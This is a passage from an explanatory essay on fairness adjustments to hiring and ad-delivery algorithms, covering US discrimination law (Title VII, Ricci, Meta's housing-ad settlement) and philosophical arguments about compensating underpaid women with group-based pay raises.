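| Fiona | 83 | Yes | 79 | **86** | **88** | **83** | **78** |
| Grace | 80 | Yes | 76 | 83 | **85** | 77 | 75 |
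| Helen | 70 | No | 70 | 77 | 70 | 75 | 65 |

The original model picks three men and one woman, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could keep the model's scores but interview men who score at least 85 and women who score at least 78. Adam, Ben, Emma and Fiona would then get interviews. Carl would lose his interview because of his sex, since a woman with his score of 84 would get one.

Rescaling the scores has the same effect. The men average 83.5 and the women 76.5, so the employer could add seven points to each woman's score. If it then interviewed the top four, it would choose the same four people. Any rescaling that keeps the order within each group, including the Employment Service's percentiles, is equivalent to setting separate thresholds on the original scores.

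A less obvious method, which researchers call a disparate learning process, uses sex to train the model but not to score applicants. The training program looks for a formula that fits the past ratings while selecting men and women at similar rates. The formula cannot add points for being a woman, so the program changes the weights on things that differ between the sexes. In the example, it replaces the four-point penalty for a career break with a five-point bonus. Adam, Ben, Fiona and Grace get interviews. Nobody's result depends directly on their own sex, but Emma loses her place to Grace, who has a lower mark, because Emma never took a break.

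The employer could also look for another model that predicts equally well, perhaps one that scores a sample of work. The work-sample model in the table picks Adam, Carl, Emma and Fiona. Ben loses his interview, but a woman with the same work sample would have lost it too.

In the last method, averaging, the employer scores every applicant twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and uses the average. This needs a model that takes sex as an input, because otherwise the two scores would be identical. Trained on the same ratings, such a model would take ten points off every woman, ignore career breaks and select all four men for interview. With averaging, Fiona gets 83 as a man and 73 as a woman, so her score is 78. An applicant's own sex no longer matters, and Fiona replaces Emma, who has a lower mark. Men still get three of the four places, because averaging removes the model's response to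 sex but not the difference in test marks.

In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) tested averaging on three public datasets with three kinds of model. Averaging cut the gap in selection rates by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. They also proved that the method equalises selection rates under certain assumptions, but the example shows how easily those assumptions can fail.

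### Hiding the trait when the model decides

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, found that a disparate learning process can harm the people it is supposed to help. The process seems like a good compromise because it gives the employer similar selection rates without treating any applicant differently by sex.

One simulation modelled an employer that had always hired on experience alone. Women averaged about five years of experience and men about 11. The data also included hair length, which had never affected hiring. A standard method for reducing the gap in hiring rates made them nearly equal by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and helped some long-haired men.

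They then used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers simulated bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's results to rejections. The same method changed 43 admissions to rejections in the test data, including those of five women whose records resembled men's.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that separate thresholds are the most accurate way to reach any given pair of selection rates. If the employer has decided to interview two men and two women, it does best to take the two highest scorers of each sex, because any other choice replaces someone with a lower scorer. On the admissions data, separate thresholds gave a ratio of 78.3%, barely above the blind method's 77.6% at the same accuracy. On a census income dataset the difference was much larger, 52.9% against 29%.

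The proof assumes the scores are accurate estimates. If managers underrated women, the scores may be wrong for both sexes, and thresholds will pick the wrong people within each sex. Thresholds are also the method Congress most clearly banned for hiring tests, so an employer can't adopt them just because they work better.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a concern about incentives. A blind method applied to graduate admissions favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning. This would put a woman who wants to enter machine learning at a disadvantage and could deepen the divide between the fields.

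Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) question whether fairness costs accuracy. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, they study COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and argue that accuracy is a poor measure of cost when the data are biased. Rearrest data are biased because they partly reflect police behaviour. The same argument applies to the employer's ratings if there is evidence that managers biased them, but it does not justify closing a gap that comes from a real difference in skill.

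### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An employer can avoid most of these problems by choosing among models that are about equally accurate, but it has to find those models first. Researchers call them the Rashomon set. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that disparate-impact law gives firms a reason to explore this set before a claimant does.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) addresses the usual objection that a search could go on forever because the next model might always be better. It proposes a statistical procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough, based on the idea that training more models brings diminishing returns. Suppose a firm can train any number of equally accurate models that each select 50% of men, and the share of women they select follows a bell curve centered on 35%, with a standard deviation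 of two percentage points.

| Models trained | Women selected by the best one, on average | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 0.70 |
| 10 | 38.1% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 40.0% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 41.5% | 0.83 |

Training 900 more models after the first hundred adds only 1.5 points, so at some stage it becomes reasonable to stop.

A claimant has a harder task because she starts without the model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the straightforward ways of finding an alternative require the trained model or much of its training data. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* face a similar obstacle.

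The search also shows how arbitrary an individual result can be. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes this concern in the research on equally accurate models. If Ben gets an interview under one model but not under another that is just as accurate, he might reasonably ask why his career should depend on which one the employer picked.

Test designers tried something similar long before machine learning. After five Black candidates failed the Illinois licensing exam for insurance agents in 1976, the Golden Rule Insurance Company sued the state and the Educational Testing Service. The settlement required the designers to prefer questions that at least 40% of all candidates answered correctly, and for which the rates of correct answers among Black and white candidates were within about 15 percentage points of each other. Every candidate took the same exam, and the examiners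 marked it the same way.

The National Academies committee reported that the procedure narrowed the gap in scores only modestly. There were too few interchangeable questions to choose from, and the questions with the smallest gaps tended to be very easy or very hard, so the 40% rule excluded many of them. Firms searching for models may face similar limits if their data contain few good predictors.

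### Building a model and deciding a case

Legal scholars disagree about whether using race to build a model is discrimination. Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that courts don't reject every racial classification. She distinguished between using race to decide what a person deserves and using it to work out which other facts are good predictors for a group. For example, if unstable housing predicts loan default among white borrowers but not among Black ones, a lender that ignores race will misjudge some members of both groups.

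Her argument is weaker for hiring. Bent's imaginary city also used race only to decide how much weight to give other evidence, but subsection (l) would still forbid that. Changing Carl's sex would also change his score under any model that weights the same evidence differently for men and women, so the model would fail the but-for test.

Pauline Kim argues more narrowly in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that employers can lawfully consider race when they repair unrepresentative data or reconsider what a model should predict. She compares these steps to lawful uses of race that employers already make, such as collecting demographic data or trying to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. She also argues that because there is no single correct model, nobody has a right to the results of the one that existed before the employer thought about race.

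This is persuasive if the employer chooses its model before anyone applies, but less so if it has already run one model and replaces it after seeing the names. Carl could then point to a list that included him, much as the firefighters in *Ricci* could.

Bent starts from the opposite assumption, that a race-aware model is disparate treatment unless the employer can justify it. He considers defending such models as voluntary affirmative action under *Weber* and *Johnson*, or with a strong basis in evidence under *Ricci*. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, also expected courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action. They warned that courts had already turned against numerical weights for race in university admissions cases. They proposed relying instead on government contracting cases, under which an institution can use race to remedy discrimination it was responsible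 for, if the remedy is proportionate.

Ho and Xiang's approach suits the example better than a general preference would. If the employer can prove that its managers took ten points off women's ratings, it has a reason to correct the ratings and retrain the model, but no comparable reason to guarantee women half the interviews. However, their approach would require evidence that many employers lack, and the contracting cases they rely on concern public bodies.

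Bent's view, unlike Kim's, would require employers to have strong evidence of their own wrongdoing before they may repair a model. A firm under that rule might prefer not to test its model at all.

Testing without adjusting should be legally safer. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) argues that the Constitution restricts classifying people in order to distribute benefits or burdens, and that courts have not treated classifying them for an audit the same way. An employer that records applicants' sex to calculate a ratio has not yet taken anything from Carl, whose claim begins when the employer uses the ratio to change who gets an interview.

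### The methods under both doctrines

| Method | Does a person's own sex affect the result? | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds or rescaled scores | Yes | Banned for employment tests; elsewhere the user needs a recognised defence | Removes the gap |
| Sex used only in training | Not directly, but traits linked to sex do | At risk if the new weights are deliberate proxies | Narrows the gap, but the weights may be hard to justify |
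| Another equally accurate model | No | Strongest if the employer chooses it before anyone applies | Narrows the gap and may be the alternative the law requires |
| Averaging over both sexes | No | Hard to attack, since it sets no target for either sex | May leave a gap that the employer must justify |

Separate thresholds for each group would probably violate subsection (l) even if the employer had a strong basis in evidence that its model was unlawful. Under *Ricci*, that evidence would give the employer a defence to an ordinary disparate-treatment claim, but subsection (l) contains no such defence, and the employer could stop using the model instead.

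Using sex only in training is harder to judge. Lipton and colleagues thought such methods fit *Ricci* fairly well, because the employer designs the test in advance and then applies it to everyone. But the bonus for career breaks exists only because more women than men take them. A court could treat it as a proxy for sex, and an employer would struggle to explain why a break makes someone better at the job.

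The text of Title VII strongly supports replacing a model with an equally accurate, less discriminatory one. An employer that refuses a suitable less discriminatory alternative can be liable, so it would be strange if adopting the alternative were also unlawful. But the Constitution overrides the statute. In *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) imagine an employer that finds its screening model selects white applicants at a much higher rate than Black applicants. The employer then either retrains the model on reweighted data or adopts a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They think a court following *Ricci* could regard either step as racial discrimination, and that the logic of *Callais* would permit race-conscious changes only to counter intentional discrimination.

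Banks and colleagues describe where the law may be heading without endorsing it. They also accept that *Ricci* can be limited to employers that discard results people have already earned. If the Supreme Court extends *Callais* to employment, averaging would be easier to defend than searching for smaller gaps, because averaging prevents the model from responding to race and does not aim at any particular racial result. But averaging leaves some disparities in place, so the Court could protect the method that does less for the disadvantaged group.

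Banks and colleagues add that an employer may have to choose which disparity to reduce. A model can select two groups at similar rates, make mistakes about them at similar rates, or give scores that mean the same thing for both, but it usually can't do all three. In the carpenters' case, the test's predictions for Black carpenters who failed met the usual standard for bias, yet the test would have excluded half of the good Black carpenters. Title VII gives judges little guidance on which of these facts should matter more.

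### Meta's housing advertisements

The best-known adjustment in use came from a lawsuit that the Justice Department settled with Meta, Facebook's owner, in June 2022 over how the company delivered housing ads. Chien and colleagues report that Meta had to stop using traits such as race and sex to target these ads, develop a non-discriminatory alternative and pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act.

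The difficult part was delivery, because an advertiser chooses a broad audience but Facebook decides which of those people see the ad. It does this through an automatic auction based partly on how likely each person is to respond. An ad for flats can therefore reach mostly women even if the landlord wanted to reach everyone.

In January 2023 Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System. While an ad is running, the system compares the people who have seen it with the audience eligible to see it. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but 62% of the views, the gap is 12 percentage points. A program trained by trial and error then adjusts the ad's bids to shrink the gap. It works from group totals with random noise added, and does not receive the sex or race of individual users.

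Facebook does not ask users for their race, so Meta estimated it from surnames and postcodes. Suppose half the people with a user's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the user's postcode. The estimated chance that the user is Black is then 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. Individual guesses are often wrong, but Meta needed only the totals.

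The settlement set targets for the end of 2023. The gap had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer checked the results.

Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside Meta in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They found that it reduced the gaps, but that advertisers paid more for each person they reached. They also criticised the settlement for counting views instead of people, since one person can see the same ad many times. The settlement also allowed Meta to close a gap by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other.

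Meta's system resembles methods that use the trait only in training, and Lipton and colleagues' criticism may apply to it. To reach more men without knowing who is a man, a program has to favour users whose other characteristics suggest they are men. But the harm to any individual is small, since missing one ad is much less serious than losing a job.

The government would now find it harder to defend the racial part of the system. Estimating race to measure a gap is a kind of audit, but changing bids to close the gap distributes a benefit, even if it is only a chance to see an advertisement. The government also required the adjustment, so a court that followed *Callais* might ask what intentional discrimination it was meant to remedy.

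Court oversight of the settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to keep the system running, although the Fair Housing Act still applies to its advertisements.

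## Whether adjusting one group's outcomes is fair

A raise for women only can be unlawful and still fair, or lawful and still unfair. The law settles many points by fixed rules, such as the limit of two years' back pay before a charge, and a moral argument can ignore them. It has to supply its own reasons instead. The case for the raise rests on five claims:

1. The pay gap results from wrongs.
2. People who lost by a wrong should be where they would have been without it.
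3. The estimate shows who lost, and how much.
4. It is fair for this employer to pay.
5. The raise does not wrong the people who miss it.

If all five claims are true, the employer may raise the women's pay and perhaps ought to. Courts apply the second claim as make-whole relief, but only after someone has proved discrimination. The employer in the example has not proved discrimination, so it needs all five claims to be true.

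### Wrongs and bad luck

The pay regression shows a gap but not whether anyone did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* distinguishes reparation, which responds to a wrong, from compensation, which makes up for a loss whatever caused it, as when an insurer pays for storm damage. An employer could therefore compensate women without deciding whether anyone had wronged them.

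But it would then struggle to explain why it left men out. Under the last-salary rule, a man whose previous job paid $46,000 starts on $50,600, the same as the average woman with his record, so he loses as much by the rule as she does. A reason to help her and not him has to come from why their old salaries were low. Hers might have been low because of discrimination and his because he had worked for a small charity, but the employer rarely knows either history.

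A defender of the raise can reply that the record may be tainted. The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1978 that some white applicants have better qualifications only because they never faced the obstacles that Black applicants did. If the same is true of men and women, qualifications are a tainted control, like rank, and the regression understates the damage. Whether it is true is a factual question, and the answer may differ between careers.

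People also disagree about what counts as a wrong, and more salary data would not settle the disagreement. Some think an employer wrongs a woman only through prejudice or carelessness, so a firm that innocently matched past salaries has wronged nobody. Others think a firm also does wrong if it passes on another employer's discrimination when it could easily stop.

### Where she would have been

The best-known philosophical version of the second claim is in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). Nozick thought people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, however unequal the result. If someone breaks the rules of just acquisition or transfer, a principle of rectification applies. *Who Owes What?* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, explains this principle as a counterfactual test, in which we estimate what everyone would own if the injustice had not happened,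 then move resources until actual holdings match.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised this test in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992), an article about land taken from indigenous peoples. Any estimate of what the owners would have today depends on what they would have chosen to do with the land. We can predict those choices, but Waldron thought the prediction carries no moral weight because it is "the act of choosing that has authority" (quoted in Føllesdal, *Indigenous Minorities and the Shadow of Injustice Past*). He also imagined a man who loses his land in a reckless but voluntary bet and accepts the result. That man may wonder why the estimate protects other people from the mistakes they might have made.

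The Pomona notes add that Nozick would struggle to answer, because in his theory only actual agreements transfer property. If I would have paid you to sing me to sleep but never agreed to, I owe you nothing.

These objections are strong when the wrong is 150 years old, but much weaker for a salary. The woman earning $54,000 did choose the job and do the work. If a manager took $3,000 off her pay because of her sex, the estimate only has to replace the manager's choice, and the firm has little ground to object if we assume it would have followed its own pay rules. What she might have done with the money doesn't matter either, just as an employer still owes overdue wages to a worker who might have gambled them away.

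The objections get stronger as the estimate covers more of her career. At the firm with the biased pay formula, the woman's shortfall was $3,000 from bias in setting her pay, and $13,000 once it included bias in promotion. In *Ancient Wrongs and Modern Rights* (2004, first published 1981), the philosopher George Sher asked how far such claims extend over time, and distinguished the automatic effects of a wrong from effects that also depend on what the victim did afterwards. The $3,000 is automatic, since she has already done the work it pays for. The other $10,000 is mostly pay for a senior job that she never did. The chance to do that job was worth something, but probably less than the full $10,000.

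Sher thought that claims to compensation tend to fade as people's own choices come to explain more of their position. But a claim for a loss that simply continues does not fade in this way. Suppose a woman's starting salary is $3,000 too low and everyone at the firm receives a 3% raise each year. After ten raises she is underpaid by $4,032 a year, and she has lost about $34,400 over the first ten years. We can calculate these losses without guessing what she would have chosen.

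Daniel Butt (2013), in *Inheriting rights to reparation*, argues that unpaid debts can grow. He imagines a gambler who loses all his savings at roulette every year and is owed money by an offender who refuses to pay for ten years. If the offender had paid at once, the money would be gone by now, but Butt thinks the gambler is still owed it because the offender has gone on refusing after every bet. In another example, a driver injures a woman shortly before she starts a medical degree. Prompt payment for her treatment would have let her take up her place. Without it, she ends up in a worse-paid job, so she is owed far more than the hospital bill.

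Butt concludes that the debt can go up but not down. He admits that victims could abuse a rule that let them choose the most expensive moment, for example by demanding every day that the offender bet the money at long odds, then claiming the winnings from whichever bet would have won. His argument applies better to an employer that found a shortfall and ignored it than to one that has only just discovered it.

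Even if the employer owes her money for the past, it doesn't follow that she should earn more for ever. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) imagines groups on a plain who each have a waterhole. One group forces its way into another's, which is unjust. Then a drought dries up the intruders' waterhole, and justice now requires the two groups to share. Waldron treats compensation for the original invasion as a separate question. In *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, Harrison makes the related argument that changed circumstances can end a claim to get something back without ending a claim to reparation.

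Correcting pay has the same two parts. Suppose a firm underpaid a woman by $3,000 a year for five years and then put everyone on a fair pay scale. Her salary is now right, but the firm still owes her $15,000 plus interest for the past underpayment. If it paid her $3,000 a year above the scale instead of a lump sum, it would clear the debt in a little over five years and overpay her from then on.

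### Who lost, and how much

A group estimate of lost pay, like the formula awards for lost jobs, can be right in total and wrong for most of the people it covers. Suppose ten women with the same record earn $3,000 less on average than similar men because one bad manager cost three of them $10,000 each. An employer that relies on the average and gives each woman $3,000 leaves those three $7,000 short and compensates the other seven for pay they didn't lose.

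The adjustment spends $30,000, but only $9,000 of that reaches the three victims. Together they are still owed $21,000, while the other women receive $21,000 they were not owed. This is better for the victims than doing nothing. Whether it is better overall depends on how bad it is to pay the wrong people, which is partly a question of values.

Although Nozick was a critic of redistribution, he was willing to consider group estimates. He suggested that a society without good historical records might use a "rough rule of thumb" to rectify injustice. If victims of injustice usually end up worse off than they would have been, and the poorest group is the most likely to contain victims of the worst injustices, then the society might arrange things so that its poorest group does as well as possible. He thought this particular rule might be implausible, but he said that his theory could not be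 used to condemn a scheme of transfer payments unless it was clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme.

His reasoning does not extend easily to an employer, because he was writing about societies that lack information. A firm usually has personnel files, and a group average is a poor substitute for reading them. If the firm lost the files or never kept them, the women have a stronger argument for using the average, much as doubts about the figures counted against the employer in *Pettway*.

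In *Preferential Hiring* (1973), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended university hiring preferences for women and Black applicants as amends for their past exclusion, at least where the candidates were equally qualified. She compared this with the preference that veterans receive for civil service jobs. Robert Simon replied in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action*, he and others objected that the people who gain from such preferences have good educational credentials, so they are probably among those whom past discrimination harmed least.

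Simon's objection is weaker against raising women's pay to a predicted salary, since those raises at least go to women who earn little for their record. But only women still on the payroll get them, and a woman whom the firm refused to hire, or who left because it never promoted her, may have lost far more.

Mary Anne Warren defended group preferences in 1977 by arguing that the women who gained from them had probably suffered from sexism elsewhere or would do so in future. Sher had argued in 1975 that if preferences are meant to offset unfair disadvantages, their size should vary with each person's background. Warren may be right that nearly every woman has lost something through sexism. That would justify giving every woman something, but it would not show that a woman earning $54,000 has lost $6,000 and a woman earning $60,000 has lost nothing.

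### Who should pay

In an example from the Pomona notes, Dick steals Tom's bicycle and gives it to Harry, who is innocent. Harry should give it back, and doing so leaves him no worse off than if Dick had never stolen it. But if Harry paid Dick $100 for it, returning it costs him $100 although he did nothing wrong.

An employer that underpaid a woman is in Dick's position, and it still has the money it saved. The managers responsible may have left, but a firm still owes its other debts when its managers leave. Butt makes a similar point about heirs, who must settle an estate's debts before they enjoy what remains.

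An employer that merely matched her last salary looks more like Harry, because somebody else caused the original loss. But Harry paid for what he got, whereas this employer hired her for about $4,400 a year less than a man with the same record. If it raises her pay in future, it gives up a bargain it got from someone else's wrong. Asking it to do so seems fair, though the reason is weaker than if the employer had committed the wrong itself, and the same reason would also apply to a man whose last employer had cheated him.

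Butt thinks the amount of compensation also depends on whether the wrongdoer or a third party is paying. A third party such as the state may consider how the victim is doing now and decide that she has recovered and needs nothing, but the wrongdoer can't use her recovery as an excuse. So an employer making up for society's discrimination can reasonably consider what a woman earns today, while one repaying its own underpayment owes her the money even if she has since done well.

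If the raises come out of the fund for everyone's annual increases, other employees, including women who earn more than predicted, pay for them instead of the employer. Northern Illinois avoided this by adding the $150,000 to its normal salary budget.

### The men who miss the raise

If the employer did underpay the woman and is now paying her back, the man on $54,000 has no grounds for complaint, because the money is owed to her and not to him. His complaint is serious if the employer knows only that both of them earn $6,000 less than predicted.

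Thomson accepted that job applicants have a right to equal consideration, but thought a community could override it to make amends. Her critics answered that the burden falls on young white men, who are the least likely to be responsible. Pay differs from hiring because an employer can raise a woman's salary without taking a job from a particular man. But a man who did not cause her low pay still loses the chance of the same raise.

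Warren would reply that this man has probably gained from sexism in other ways. That may well be true of men on average, but the evidence about him suggests that he gained little at this firm, where he earns the same as the woman with his record.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued instead, in *Equal Treatment and Compensatory Discrimination* (1973), that justice does not require preferences, but that they are not seriously unjust either, because the system they depart from is already unjust. He doubted that people with better credentials deserve higher pay. On this view, the man who misses the raise loses something he had no strong claim to.

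Nagel's argument may justify some preferences, but it does not fit this raise well. The employer says the woman should have $60,000 because men with her credentials earn that much. If credentials do not entitle anyone to a particular salary, she has no strong claim to that figure either.

### Two ideals of equality

Some people would still object to the raise even if every factual dispute about it were settled. In *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (2003), the law professors Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel discussed two ideals that explain why. One, which lawyers call anticlassification, is that nobody should sort people by race or sex. The other, antisubordination, is that institutions should not keep a group in an inferior position.

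| What the employer does | No classification | No subordination |
|---|---|---|
| Raises only women to their predicted pay | Unfair, because sex decides who gets the money | Fair, if women are in an inferior position there |
| Raises only men to their predicted pay | Unfair for the same reason | Usually worse, because it widens the gap |
| Raises everyone to the same floor | Fair | Fair, but some of the money does nothing for women's position |
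| Repays a woman's proven loss | Fair, because the loss decides | Fair |
| Drops the last-salary rule because women lose by it | Disputed, because the new rule is neutral and the reason for it is not | Fair |

In 1973 the philosopher Lisa Newton defended the first ideal, arguing that favouring women and Black applicants violates the "public equality which defines citizenship" just as earlier discrimination had. Supporters of the second ideal disagree. They think the earlier discrimination was wrong because it excluded people from good jobs and treated them as inferior, and that a man who misses one raise is not harmed in that way.

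Each ideal has awkward consequences. Someone who cares only about classification can object to a women-only raise but not to the last-salary rule, however much women lose by it. Someone who cares only about subordination has to say when a group has stopped being subordinate, and that ideal gives little reason to help an individual badly paid man.

Balkin and Siegel argued that the two ideals are more closely connected than this suggests, because people have to decide what counts as classification, and views about subordination have influenced their decisions. Hardly anyone objects to a pay audit, for example, though it too sorts people by sex.

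Alan Goldman, another philosopher in the debates of the 1970s, thought employers should normally hire the most competent applicant, but could give preferences for a time if opportunities were badly unequal and doing so would make them fairer in future. Whether this exception applies depends on facts, such as whether a temporary preference changes how an employer behaves afterwards. A one-off raise is hard to justify this way if the firm keeps the practice that caused the gap.

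### Four hard cases

If a careless manager misreads a man's file and a woman's file and offers each of them $6,000 too little, the firm has wronged both and should compensate both. If the manager misreads only the woman's file, the firm should compensate only her.

Often the firm can't tell which of these happened. At Northern Arizona, about 70% of the women and just over half of the white men earned less than predicted. Suppose discrimination explains the difference and only lowered women's pay. Then about 20 of every 100 women earned less than predicted because of discrimination, and 50 would have done so anyway. So a woman who earned less than predicted had at most about a 29% chance of being in that position because of discrimination, though it may also have lowered the pay of some women who would have been there anyway. Her low salary is better evidence of a wrong than a white man's.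 People who agree on these figures can still disagree about whether a 29% chance is enough to pay her and refuse him.

Suppose a firm offers everyone $54,000 but pays $60,000 to anyone who asks for it. Six of ten men ask and three of ten women do, so the men earn $57,600 on average and the women $55,800. Waldron's question about the reckless bet is relevant because four of the men also didn't ask, and nobody proposes to pay them more.

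The answer depends partly on why the women did not ask for higher pay. In experiments published in 2007, Hannah Riley Bowles, Linda Babcock and Lei Lai found that evaluators penalised women more than men for trying to negotiate. If women at this firm kept quiet because they expected that penalty, their silence was not a free choice in the ordinary sense, and the firm may owe them something it does not owe the men who kept quiet. If the firm treated every request alike, the seven women and four men who did not ask have the same complaint, that pay should not depend on haggling. The firm could resolve that complaint by paying all twenty people $56,700, which costs the same in total.

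*Children and Gender Inequality* (Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Jakob Egholt Søgaard, 2019) used Danish records to show that having children creates a long-run gap of about 20% between women's and men's earnings. Lower employment, shorter hours and lower hourly pay each account for roughly a third of it. Some of the gap may come from employers undervaluing mothers, and some from how couples divide the work at home.

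A firm that gave a woman a poor rating because she took leave should correct the rating. For the rest of the gap, the baseline could be what she would have earned if she had had no child, if she had been the father, or if she had shared the care equally with him. If they had shared it equally, his pay would probably be lower too. Choosing a baseline means deciding who ought to bear the cost of raising children, and we can't settle that with a pay regression. Whichever baseline we choose, a raise for all women is a bad answer because it pays women without children and gives nothing to a father who cut his hours to look after his children.

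Suppose a model predicts a salary of $60,000 for a woman who earns $63,000. She would have earned $66,000 if a manager had not marked her down for being a woman. A raise to the predicted level would give her nothing, but the firm still owes her $3,000 a year. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, reparation is not meant to make people equal, and a person can have a right to it while being better off than others.

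A colleague on $51,000 who was never marked down has no such claim, even though she is paid much less. Someone mainly concerned with women's position at the firm might still want to help her first. She may deserve a raise for other reasons, but if the firm helped her first, it would be giving her money that it owes to someone else.
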